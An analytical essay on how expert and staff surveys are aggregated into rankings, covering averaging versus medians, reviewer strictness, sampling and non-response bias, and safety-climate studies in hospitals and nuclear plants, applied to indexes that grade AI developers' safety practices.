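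One study simulated 100 political parties with true positions spread evenly from 0 to 10, and panels of 5 to 20 experts who differed in strictness, in how widely they spread their ratings, and in random error. The average rating was biased at every panel size, and adding experts reduced only the noise. The median recovered the true relationship almost perfectly. In a real survey of experts on European parties, switching from the average to the median or mode changed the order of parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the year and the question.

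How well the median works depends on where the true values lie. Lindstädt and colleagues spread the true values evenly, which puts many parties near the ends of the scale, where averages do worst. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, tried several sets of assumptions and found that the median performed poorly under most of them. The average did about as well as the better models when experts made small errors, and worse when they made large ones.

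Many of the grades in rankings of AI developers are at the bottom of the scale, as in the simulation by Lindstädt and colleagues. If four of seven reviewers give a company an F, worth 0, and three give it a D, worth 1, the average is 0.43 and the median is 0. The median is better if the three D's are mistakes, but it discards information if they reflect something the other four reviewers missed.

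### Strictness and spread on a small panel

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers graded the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index. Suppose that each reviewer grades every company in a domain, and that the domain score is the average of their grades. A reviewer who grades every company one full grade lower than a typical colleague would (a C instead of a B, say) lowers all nine averages by a seventh of a grade. The order stays the same, so the ranking needs no correction for uniform strictness, but the letter grades do because they will look harsher than they would with a typical reviewer.

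This holds only if the strict reviewer grades all the companies. If six reviewers give every company a 2, and a strict reviewer skips one company and gives the rest a 1, the skipped company averages 2.00 and the others 1.86. The index has six equally weighted domains, so if this happened in one of them, the difference would add about 0.02 to the skipped company's overall score. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were only 0.01 apart.

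Strictness can also change the order of companies at the bottom of the scale. Suppose three lenient reviewers give company X a D (1.0) and company Y a D− (0.7). Four strict reviewers think Y is better than X by the same margin, but consider both poor enough for an F. X then averages 0.43 and Y 0.30, although most of the panel prefers Y. If the scale had gone lower, Y would have come out ahead. This is most likely to matter in the index's Existential Safety domain, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies received an F there. Some reviewers may have graded those companies higher, because an average above zero can still be published as an F (xAI's overall score of 0.65 was).

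A reviewer who spreads grades widely can change the order of companies anywhere on the scale. Suppose six reviewers give company X a C+ (2.3) and company Y a C (2.0), while the seventh gives X a D (1.0) and Y an A− (3.7). Y averages 2.24 and X averages 2.11, even though six of the seven reviewers graded X higher. If the seventh reviewer had used the same narrow range as the others, with a C for X and a C+ for Y, X would have averaged 2.26 and Y 2.04. In a plain average, reviewers who leave larger gaps between companies have more influence on the ranking.

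Index makers could remove this effect by rescaling each reviewer's grades to the same spread, or by averaging ranks. But the seventh reviewer may have had good reason to see a large difference, perhaps because of a serious failure at X that the others overlooked. Rescaling would then discard the panel's most useful judgement. The reviewers' written reasons would help to decide whether the seventh reviewer saw a real difference or just used the scale differently.

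### Whether seven reviewers and nine companies are enough

V-Dem's model needs more data than such a panel produces. Seven reviewers grading nine companies produce 63 grades in a domain. The institute's scale has 13 possible grades, from A+ to F, so the model would have to estimate 12 cut-offs for each reviewer, or 84 in all. It would also have to estimate each reviewer's reliability and each company's quality, which brings the total to 100 unknown quantities. Researchers could still run the model with assumptions about what cut-offs usually look like, but those assumptions would largely determine the results. V-Dem can use about five experts per country because most of them rate a century or more of that country's history, and because it can also draw on ratings from more than a thousand experts on the same question.

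A simpler model, with one strictness figure and one reliability figure per reviewer, has only 23 unknowns. It is workable but adds little for this panel. Since everyone grades the same companies, strictness does not affect the companies' order except at the bottom, and nine grades per reviewer give a poor estimate of reliability.

Combining the six domains would give 378 grades. This would help if each reviewer were equally strict in every domain, but a reviewer may be stricter about governance, for example, than about current harms. The grades would also not be fully independent, because a reviewer's opinion of a company is likely to carry over from one domain to the next, much as an expert's view of a country carries over from year to year.

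For a panel of this size, a plain average is defensible if the index's makers check whether the median and the averaged ranks give a similar order. They could also borrow the idea of vignettes by adding a file on an invented company to the evidence. If each new panel graded the same file, a change in its grade would help show how much of a fall in the real companies' grades came from stricter reviewers. The file would reveal little within one edition, since the reviewers already have nine shared cases.

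## How the choice of respondents changes a ranking

Adjusting for strictness makes respondents' grades comparable, but other respondents might still have judged the organisations differently. An engineer at an AI company and an alignment researcher (someone who studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend) could use a scale in the same way and still disagree about which company is safer, because they know different things and worry about different harms. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A scientist who answered SciPinion's online poll, *Which AI Models Do Experts Use and Trust?*, said they trusted Anthropic most because it had rejected a US government proposal that OpenAI then accepted.

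An index's makers start from a list of possible respondents, called the sampling frame, and invite some or all of them. Some of those invited answer, and each may rate only the organisations they feel able to judge. People drop out at all four stages, so the mix of respondents behind a published score can differ a great deal from the mix the makers intended.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from the author lists of 43,325 papers in an online repository. In June 2024 they emailed a random selection of the people on it, then sent two reminders.

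| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 165,226 | |
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The paper's 7.6% response rate is the share who started. Anyone comparing response rates between surveys has to check which of these rows each survey reports.

### The arithmetic of a mixed sample

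If respondents fall into groups, an organisation's score is

score = sum over groups of (group's share of respondents × group's mean rating)

Suppose alignment researchers and people who work in the AI industry rate two developers, A and B, from 0 to 4 for an index. Alignment researchers give A an average of 3.0 and B an average of 2.4. Industry respondents give A an average of 2.0 and B an average of 2.6. If w is the share of respondents who are alignment researchers, A's overall average is 2.0 + w and B's is 2.6 − 0.2w.

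| Share of alignment researchers | Lab A | Lab B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.20 | 2.56 | B |
| 40% | 2.40 | 2.52 | B |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 | Tie |
| 60% | 2.60 | 2.48 | A |
| 80% | 2.80 | 2.44 | A |

The order flips when alignment researchers pass half the sample. No lab has changed its conduct and no respondent has changed their mind. For any two groups that disagree about the order, the tipping point is

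tipping share = B's lead in industry / (B's lead in industry + A's lead among alignment researchers)

Alignment researchers prefer A by 0.6 and the other group prefers B by 0.6, so A ranks first only if alignment researchers make up more than 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6), or 50%, of the sample. If they preferred A by only 0.2, they would have to make up more than 75%. If both groups preferred the same lab, no mix could reverse the order, provided that the mix was the same for both labs.

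The formula does not determine what share each group of respondents should have. Most AI researchers work on something other than safety and may know little about how any company handles it, so copying the proportions of the whole profession is not as neutral as it sounds. Industry respondents know more about company practice, but they also have more to gain from a flattering ranking. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociology of technology research predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed, and they advise scepticism towards assessors with political or financial stakes. These considerations favour different shares, and I see no calculation that would settle the choice. An index's makers can at least publish each group's mean separately, so that readers can apply other shares and see whether the ranking changes.

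### Who is on the list

People missing from the sampling frame have a weight of zero, and later adjustment cannot change that. O'Donovan and colleagues chose their repository because researchers in firms and the public sector use it too, but 77% of the respondents in their results worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The questionnaire was in English, and everyone in the sampling frame had published in English.

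A list of authors also leaves out people who do relevant work without publishing it. This is a serious gap in a ranking of AI developers, because the people who run a company's security team or decide whether to delay a release may never have written a paper. It biases the ranking towards what authors can see, which is mostly published research.

Entry requirements also affect who is on the list. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey comparing safety researchers with other AI specialists, required only one peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate work in machine learning. Most of the people on its list had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which experts rated risks from AI, accepted people with two years in a relevant role, such as a post at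 an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a government AI agency. Both groups could fairly be called experts, but someone who designs image-recognition software at a university would easily qualify for the first survey and might not for the second, while a policy analyst with no papers might qualify only for the second.

### Who receives an invitation

O'Donovan and colleagues randomly selected the people they invited, which keeps their own preferences out of that step. Smaller surveys usually rely on contacts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited its 272 experts through emails to a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals; nominations by earlier participants; self-nominations through a public form; and outreach through professional networks.

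The response rate is known only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts, 40% of the total, came through channels where it can't be calculated, because nobody can count the people who saw a public form and ignored it. Nominators also tend to suggest colleagues who share their assumptions, which leads to correlated errors and limits how much extra respondents add.

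Surveying only people invited to an event can narrow the range of opinion even more. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on threats to humanity's survival. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. In O'Donovan and colleagues' much larger sample, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

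The two figures measure different things, since a researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. But the contrast is large, and much of it probably comes from whom each survey reached. According to the survey's write-up, its respondents are a self-selected group who have probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One reader complained that the invitations favoured a single intellectual cluster, which the reader guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking in the field, and that attendees had been reading essays by its most prominent members. In reply, the survey's side agreed that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the critic did, because many attendees had probably answered before reading much of the material.

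Another commenter listed several other clusters, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and suggested judging a gathering by whether it includes the strongest critics of the majority view from each. An index's makers could apply this idea by dividing the field into groups, setting each group's share in advance and recruiting respondents until every group had enough. The result would still depend on how they drew the groups, but the choice would be visible.

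### Who answers

Non-response bias is the error that arises because people who answer differ from people who do not. Its size follows from a simple formula:

error = (1 − response rate) × (mean of those who answer − mean of those who do not)

If 10% of the people invited answer, and they rate a lab 0.3 higher than the others would have, the lab's score is 0.27 too high. At a response rate of 60%, the error would be 0.12. A larger sample does not reduce this error if the response rate stays the same. With 4,260 answers, chance alone would rarely move a percentage by more than about 1.5 points. But if fewer than 10% of those invited had answered, and the rest differed from them by 10 points, the published figure would be off by more than 9 points.

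AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by comparing its 15% response rate with the 4% rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, and adds that they do not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the wording of the AI Impacts survey, which asked respondents to forecast AI's effects, including the probability of human extinction. AI Impacts' higher response rate is a modest advantage. It lowers the first term of the formula, the share of people who did not respond, from 0.96 to 0.85, so if the people who answered were equally unrepresentative in both surveys, the errors would be nearly as large. The second term, the difference between respondents and non-respondents, matters more, and nobody observes it directly.

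An error that raises every organisation's score equally doesn't change a ranking. The ranking can change when people's likelihood of answering is correlated with their views about particular organisations. Suppose the makers of the index in the earlier example invite 100 alignment researchers and 200 people from industry, because they want industry to have two-thirds of the weight. Alignment researchers care more about the subject, so 30% of them answer, compared with 10% of the people from industry. The sample then contains 30 alignment researchers and 20 industry respondents, and lab A leads lab B by 2.60 to 2.48. With the intended shares, B would have led by 2.53 to 2.33.

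The makers can correct for this by giving each industry answer three times the weight of each alignment researcher's. That restores the balance between the groups, but it assumes that the 20 industry respondents think like the 180 who did not respond. It also makes the score depend heavily on 20 people. Samples of this size are common. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* went to 1,090 people and had a 10% response rate, leaving only about 109 answers to divide among safety researchers, AI researchers and engineers.

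### Which organisations respondents rate

Few respondents know every organisation on a list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated only the areas of risk where they had relevant knowledge, so the number of ratings per area ranged from 34 to 163. This sensibly excludes uninformed guesses, which would add only noise or hearsay, but it also means that each score comes from a different set of people.

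A company's average rises when strict respondents skip it, and this can reverse an order on which every group agrees. Suppose 50 alignment researchers and 50 industry respondents take part. Alignment researchers give lab A 2.9 and lab B 3.0, while the harsher industry respondents give A 1.9 and B 2.0. Everyone rates B, but only 10 industry respondents feel they know A well enough to rate it. A's average is then 2.73 and B's is 2.50, so A ranks first although both groups prefer B. Averaging within each group and then combining the groups in fixed, equal shares gives A 2.40 and B 2.50, which matches both groups' preference. An index's makers can do this only if they have recorded which group each respondent belongs to, and it will not help if the 10 industry respondents who rate A are mostly its admirers.

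Familiarity has a stronger effect when a survey asks people to pick one company. In comments on the SciPinion poll, one scientist who chose OpenAI explained that their main experience was with its products, "so I can't really judge the others". Another chose Google "probably because i use them a lot". A company with more users will tend to collect more of these votes, whatever its conduct. SciPinion describes the respondents only as its expert community and doesn't explain how members joined or who was asked, so the poll's tallies can't be used to rank companies on trust.

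Surveys can instead let respondents decline to choose, and many do. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a poll that asked 1,566 registered voters in the United States which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google ranked as the most trusted, although only 10% chose it, while 59% chose none of the companies or were unsure.

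### Machine-learning researchers on named companies

Surveys of AI experts in 2025 and 2026 have mostly asked about risks and forecasts, not particular developers. A survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, published in 2021, remains useful for its expert ratings of named companies, but its respondents answered in September and October 2019, before Anthropic existed and three years before the release of ChatGPT.

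The team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 of them (17%) answered. Some had papers at the 2018 conferences, while others had papers from 2015 and had already answered a survey in 2016.

Each respondent saw five randomly chosen actors from a longer list that included companies, militaries and international organisations. They rated how much they trusted each one to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). At the fourth point of selection, random assignment prevents respondents from rating only the companies they know or like, but it leaves fewer ratings for each company. Five ratings from each of 524 people make 2,620 at most. If the list had 20 actors, each would receive about 131 ratings. With a typical spread of 0.9 between respondents, two companies'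 scores would then need to differ by roughly 0.2 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Researchers placed moderate trust in most Western technology companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, but little in Facebook and the Chinese companies. The gap in trust between Western and Chinese companies was wider among respondents who had studied in the United States than among those who had studied in China. By the group-share formula, recruiting more respondents who had studied in China would have narrowed the measured gap, even with no change at the companies.

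This difference does not show which group was right. People educated in the United States may have relied on news coverage that was hostile to Chinese companies, people educated in China may have felt loyal to them, or each group may have known the companies nearer home better. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of people in China who use DeepSeek and ChatGPT, reports an advantage for the domestic product. It also measures trust in the central government, which allows a test of whether confidence in a country's institutions carries over to its AI systems. But its respondents are users, and a question about whether they would share ideas with a chatbot is narrower than one about the developer's safety practices.

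Zhang and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2018 survey of the American public. The two groups differed most clearly on the military. Americans trusted the US military with AI more than they trusted most other actors, while the researchers put national militaries near the bottom and gave more trust to scientific and international organisations. A ranking of actors would therefore look very different depending on which group was asked. Both groups had little trust in Facebook.

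The 2026 Veleonis poll is a more recent measure of American opinion, though it covered general favourability as well as responsible AI. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average margin of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. OpenAI had received a moderate score from researchers in 2019, but the two surveys were seven years apart and used different questions, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of who answered from the effect of what OpenAI did in between.

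Zhang and colleagues also compared respondents with non-respondents. Such a comparison can use only public information about the non-respondents, such as where they work and how often others cite them. If the two groups look alike, that rules out some forms of non-response bias. But people with strong feelings about the companies may still have been more likely to reply, which is the form of bias that matters most for a survey about trust.

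### Respondents with a side

Balancing respondents by profession or country will not remove a bias that comes from some other trait, such as their politics. Political scientists have studied this in surveys that ask experts to place parties on a left-right scale. One such survey also asked how close each party was to the expert's own views. Luigi Curini (2010) used those answers to estimate the experts' positions and found that their politics could affect where they placed the parties.

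The finding could mean that experts call a party extreme because they dislike it, or that they dislike it because they have good reason to think it extreme. Grades of AI developers would be ambiguous in the same way. A researcher who distrusts a company and gives it a low grade may be prejudiced, or may have learned something from former staff.

If it is a bias, the corrections for strictness will not remove it, because they assume that a respondent applies the same cut-offs to every case, while a partisan respondent is generous to one party and harsh to its rival. Vignettes about invented parties or companies would not reveal it either, because respondents have no loyalty to any of them. Recruiting people with opposing sympathies can cancel the bias, but only if the makers of an index know what those sympathies are. Asking respondents about them, separately from the grades, would take little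 effort.

University rankings have a simpler version of the problem, because many of them use reputation surveys in which academics, who all work at universities themselves, name the best institutions in their field. Suppose 1,000 academics each name one university. Sixty of them work at Northfield and ten at Southgate (both invented), and all seventy vote for their employer. Of the rest, 50 name Northfield and 80 name Southgate. Northfield wins by 110 votes to 90, although academics who work at neither university prefer Southgate.

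QS, which publishes a well-known world university ranking, does not let academics vote for their own institution. This removes the direct effect of a large staff but leaves votes from graduates and collaborators, who are also more numerous for large universities. Industry respondents in a ranking of AI developers would need the same rule, since a few large companies employ much of the workforce. But the rule would also stop the people who know most about a company's internal practices from rating it, and whether they would judge those practices better than outsiders is a separate question.

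### The respondents behind corruption scores

Critics of the Corruption Perceptions Index have long argued that its experts are often based abroad and that this produces a "foreign elite bias", especially against poor countries. Transparency International's *Putting public sector corruption on the map* accepts that the index largely captures the opinions of internationally focused experts, typically with a corporate background, a high level of education or both, but it denies that there is robust evidence of a resulting bias.

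Transparency International's main evidence is a comparison of its 2014 index scores with the share of ordinary people in each country who reported paying bribes in its 2013 public survey. The correlation was −0.64, which is negative because a higher score means less perceived corruption. It describes this as a close relationship between expert perceptions and what people experience.

A correlation of −0.64 means that the two measures share about 41% of their variation, which leaves much room for disagreement. Transparency International reasonably replies that nobody should expect a perfect match, since the index also covers nepotism, kickbacks and influence-peddling. But this broader coverage also weakens the test, because a mismatch could come from biased experts or from forms of corruption that bribery surveys leave out.

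A deeper problem is that a bias against poor countries could strengthen the correlation between experts' ratings and bribery rates. Bribery is more common in poor countries, so experts who marked a country down just for being poor would often be right by accident. Suppose that fair-minded experts' ratings would correlate with bribery rates at 0.64 (ignoring the sign), that poverty correlates with bribery at 0.6, and that the experts' other errors have nothing to do with poverty. If the experts also marked countries down by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of poverty, the correlation would rise to 0.74. The biased experts would do better on Transparency International's test than the fair ones, but some poor countries with little corruption would score far too low.

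Its other evidence is a comparison with public opinion of political parties, parliament, the police, the courts and public officials. It reports that in most countries where experts see a corruption problem, the public does too. This is evidence against the idea that educated business people are out of touch with everyone else, and better evidence than the bribery figures. However, it provides little evidence about countries where experts see few problems and the public sees many, which is where one would expect elites to judge countries like their own too favourably.

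Transparency International also points to safeguards at its sources, which it says give experts clear guidelines and always have their ratings peer reviewed. Peer review can catch one analyst's unusual rating, but it is much less likely to catch an assumption that the analyst and the reviewer share. It is also hard to see how it would work for the executive surveys used in the index.

Robust evidence of a foreign elite bias is lacking partly because no one has run tests that could find it. A better test would be whether poorer countries get lower scores than richer ones with similar bribery rates. Even a clear gap would not prove bias, since poor countries may have more of the corruption that bribery surveys miss. It would be more informative to have local and foreign experts answer the same questions about the same countries, adjust their ratings for strictness using vignettes, and see whether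 the foreign ratings fall further below the local ones in poorer countries. If they did, the index makers would still have to find out which group was mistaken, because local experts may have their own reasons to be kind to a government they live under.

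## Whether outsiders, managers or staff should describe a safety culture

Most of the respondents discussed so far judge organisations from outside. Researchers who study hospitals and nuclear plants usually ask the people who work there, using questionnaires that measure safety climate. In healthcare, *Speaking Up and Taking Action* defines safety climate as staff's perceptions of how much priority their organisation gives to safety, and treats it as the surface of the underlying safety culture. Staff see what happens when a deadline conflicts with a safety check, which outsiders rarely do. But senior managers and front-line workers often describe the same workplace differently, so anyone building an index from insiders' answers still has to choose which insiders to ask.

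### How a safety climate questionnaire works

In a safety climate questionnaire, staff rate how far they agree with a list of statements. Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Safety climate in hospitals*, had 713 Austrian nurses and midwives rate 19 statements from 1 to 5, and the average score was about 4.1. Typical statements from other questionnaires are "My manager seriously considers staff suggestions for improving patient safety" and, in nuclear plants, "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Researchers reverse the scores for statements that describe bad practice, such as a manager wanting people to take shortcuts under pressure, so that a high score always means a better climate. They then average each person's answers, and average those results to get a score for the ward, hospital or plant.

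That last average is useful only if colleagues are describing something they share. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, checked this before they gave each US nuclear plant a score. One of their tests produces a number called F, which compares the differences between plants' averages with the differences that would arise by chance if all plants were alike. If k is the average number of respondents per plant,

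share of the variation that lies between plants = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + k)

reliability of a plant's average = (F − 1) / F

For the whole questionnaire, F was 3.71, with about 46 respondents per plant. Only about 6% of the variation in people's scores was therefore between plants, and the rest was disagreement among colleagues at the same plant. Averaging 46 people's scores removes much of the effect of that disagreement and brings the reliability of a plant's average to 0.73, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. For the six statements about willingness to raise concerns, F was 2.06, so the reliability was only about 0.51. Differences between plants were hardest to detect on some of the subjects most relevant to whether staff speak up.

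Colleagues, like experts, may agree and still be wrong. Unanswered questions can also distort a score. Glarcher and colleagues found that nurses and midwives most often skipped the statements about management, leadership by physicians and the handling of adverse events. These statements also received the lowest ratings. If the people who skipped them had the worst opinions, the average score makes the hospitals' climate look better than it was.

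### Managers and front-line staff

The largest comparison of ranks is *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* (2008), by the health services researcher Sara Singer and her colleagues. They surveyed 18,361 people at 92 hospitals and calculated the percentage of "problematic responses", or answers that indicate a poor safety climate. The percentage was 4.8 points higher among front-line workers than among senior managers, or about 1.4 times as high. Among supervisors, it was 3.1 points higher than among senior managers.

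Smaller studies usually find a gap in the same direction. In *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture*, 23 managers rated the statement about managers considering staff suggestions 4.26 out of 5 on average, while 137 registered nurses rated it 3.58 and 163 practical nurses 3.48. The managers were partly rating themselves, which may explain some of the difference. However, they also rated the hospital's top management 0.7 points higher than practical nurses did on whether it promotes patient safety. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* reports that 10.2% of physicians' answers were problematic, compared with 7.5% of managers', after adjusting for other differences between the two groups.

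An earlier Chinese study, *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, found a less consistent pattern. Managers gave far fewer problematic answers than physicians or nurses about resources for safety (1% against 9%). But on psychological safety (whether people feel able to speak up), managers gave problematic answers 11% of the time, compared with about 7% for physicians and 6% for nurses. So an index's makers can't correct managers' answers by subtracting a fixed amount.

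Ratings differ by profession as well as by rank. Physicians in *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on working conditions, leadership, and safety climate* gave better ratings than nurses on seven of 14 scales, while nurses gave better ratings on two (communication openness and handoffs between shifts and units). Nelson, Stone and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Safety Climate*, compared two kinds of safety specialist at 149 California hospitals and found that infection-control specialists thought senior management was more engaged with safety than quality directors did (21.4 against 20.4 on their scale). A hospital's score therefore depends on the mix of jobs among the people who answer, just as a ranking of AI developers depends on the mix of researchers and industry staff.

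### Whose answers track safety outcomes

The gap between managers' and staff's answers does not show who is right, because managers may know about improvements that a nurse on one ward has not seen. *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (Singer and colleagues, 2009) compared survey answers from 91 US hospitals with the rate of potentially avoidable complications in their Medicare records. Hospitals where front-line staff reported a better safety climate had fewer of these complications, but senior managers' answers did not predict them. Later papers, including *Enhancing hospital safety*, cite this link between front-line climate and patient safety.

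This result is the best available evidence for asking front-line staff, but a hospital has few senior managers, so their average is noisier than that of front-line staff. Noise alone would weaken the correlation between the managers' average and outcomes. The result shows that a survey of senior managers is a poor guide to safety, but not that each manager knows less than each nurse.

The link between safety climate and outcomes also depends on which outcome is measured. A scoping review, *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, describes a study of surgery at 49 hospitals with 871 respondents, about 18 per hospital. Hospitals with better scores had fewer complications after surgery, but scores were not significantly associated with deaths or readmissions.

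### The study of US nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues had an advantage over most hospital researchers, because the nuclear industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, collect detailed performance data on every plant. They randomly selected about 100 people at each site from the plants' staff lists, which included long-term contractors. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 people, of whom 3,031 (48%) responded. Removing incomplete answers left 2,876 respondents from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7 and could choose "do not know" if they had no opportunity to observe something. The average score was 5.61.

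The researchers then correlated each site's average with eleven performance measures for 2010 and again for 2011. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems.

| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Complaints to the regulator from people at the site | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that point to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 |
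| Findings about human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Findings about failure to identify and fix problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Recurring problems that the regulator considers unresolved | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
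| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation stronger than about 0.25 is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen of the 22 correlations were that strong, when chance alone would produce about one. Each of the thirteen accounts for between 7% and 21% of the variation in performance. The link is real but modest, so a plant's staff survey could not replace an inspection.

Morrow and colleagues say the links were more consistent for the same year than for the following one, but the average correlation for the overall score, ignoring the sign, was nearly the same in both years (0.26 in 2010 and 0.27 in 2011). They also report that all nine groups of statements, entered into one calculation, together accounted for 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. Nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15% of the variation among 63 sites, so the lower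 figures are weaker evidence of a link than they seem.

The group of statements about a "questioning attitude", which covers whether people promptly identify and report conditions that affect safety, had correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 with complaints to the regulator in the two years. The group about personal responsibility correlated with few of the measures. Almost everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility (the average was 6.54 out of 7). People describe their own attitudes more favourably than their colleagues', so questions about what happens in the workplace are more informative.

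Staff accidents, the outcome that most safety research uses, had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. Accidents were rare at these plants, so their rate is a noisy measure. An accident such as tripping on a staircase also has little to do with how well a plant controls its reactor. An index that checked an AI developer's safety culture against an easily counted type of minor harm could have the same problem.

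### Injuries also change the climate

Across many industries, better safety climate goes with fewer injuries. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 in six studies of organisations, and Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 in eleven. Sharon Clarke (2006) found 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents and 0.35 in six that followed workers over time (both reported without the minus sign). The correlations with safe behaviour that employees reported themselves were stronger, between 0.43 and 0.61. This is probably partly because the same employees answered both sets of questions, and a cheerful or loyal employee will give good answers to both.

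A correlation between workers' ratings of safety climate and injuries does not show that a good climate prevents injuries. Suppose two factories are equally careful, and one has a serious accident in March. If researchers survey both in June, workers at the factory that had the accident will probably rate its safety lower. The ratings would then correlate with injuries even though the climate before March was the same in both factories.

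Beus and colleagues compared studies that measured climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterwards, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Clarke found a stronger link in studies that followed workers forward, which fits the opposite view, but there were only six such studies. Morrow and colleagues cite a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin (2006), in which a group's climate predicted its members' motivation, and their safety behaviour predicted accidents the following year, but climate did not predict those accidents directly. The nuclear study cannot settle the question either, because it surveyed staff only once, in the middle of 2010, and that year's performance data include shutdowns they already knew about when they answered.

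Whether low staff ratings come before accidents or after them matters less if an index is meant to describe how an organisation behaves now, since workers who lower their ratings after an accident may be responding to good evidence. It matters a great deal if readers use the index to predict a rare disaster, because staff at an organisation that has avoided accidents by luck have not yet had one to make them revise their opinions.

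### What outsiders can see at AI developers

The Future of Life Institute asks outside reviewers to judge the internal climate at AI developers, using an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". The institute's staff collect six kinds of evidence for it: documented whistleblowing cases; the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from revealing information or criticising the company; signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent; third-party evidence of whether employees feel safe speaking up; leaks; and departures linked to safety governance. Separate indicators cover the written whistleblowing policies.

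This evidence has the same weakness as counting court cases to measure corruption. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing incidents, disputes over agreements or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That could mean staff have no complaints, they are afraid to speak up, or journalists have not looked. Google's entry is much longer, but two of its recent cases concern the conduct of managers in sales and cloud computing, and a tribunal judge dismissed the claims in one of them. The institute takes few leaks as a sign that a company resolves concerns internally, but strict surveillance of staff would also reduce leaks.

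The institute's best-practice notes describe an approach closer to that of nuclear researchers. A company should have run at least one anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". England's health service, where 71.5% of staff feel safe raising clinical concerns, would narrowly pass a similar test. None of the nine companies' entries lists a staff survey, but the entries are based on an incomplete search of evidence up to June 2026, and companies may run surveys without publishing them.

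European rules don't require companies to survey their staff about safety culture. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists anonymous staff surveys as one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3, so a company could point to the others and never run one. The surveys would cover whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the reporting channels and understand the company's safety framework. The measure sets no sample size or pass mark and doesn't call for companies to publish results. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter, which contains the measure, applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute cites Measure 8.3 in its evidence for reviewers, but mentions only the example about informing workers of whistleblower protections.

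Because the health service's survey results are published regularly, *We are not getting safer* (2024) could report that the share of staff who felt secure raising clinical concerns had fallen to a five-year low, and that ambulance trusts did particularly badly. Nobody can compare AI developers in these ways, either over time or with one another.

Public information from staff at these companies is mostly testimony. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department after talking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee thought their laboratory had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Others doubted their laboratory's containment or cybersecurity. Such accounts can reveal specific failures that no questionnaire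 would ask about. But Gladstone did not name the speakers or their companies, and nobody knows how many colleagues would have disagreed, so the accounts can't be used to rank companies.

Even if all nine companies published surveys, researchers could not validate them the way Morrow and colleagues did. With so few companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The correlations in the nuclear study were all well below that, so an equally good survey of AI staff would probably appear unrelated to outcomes.

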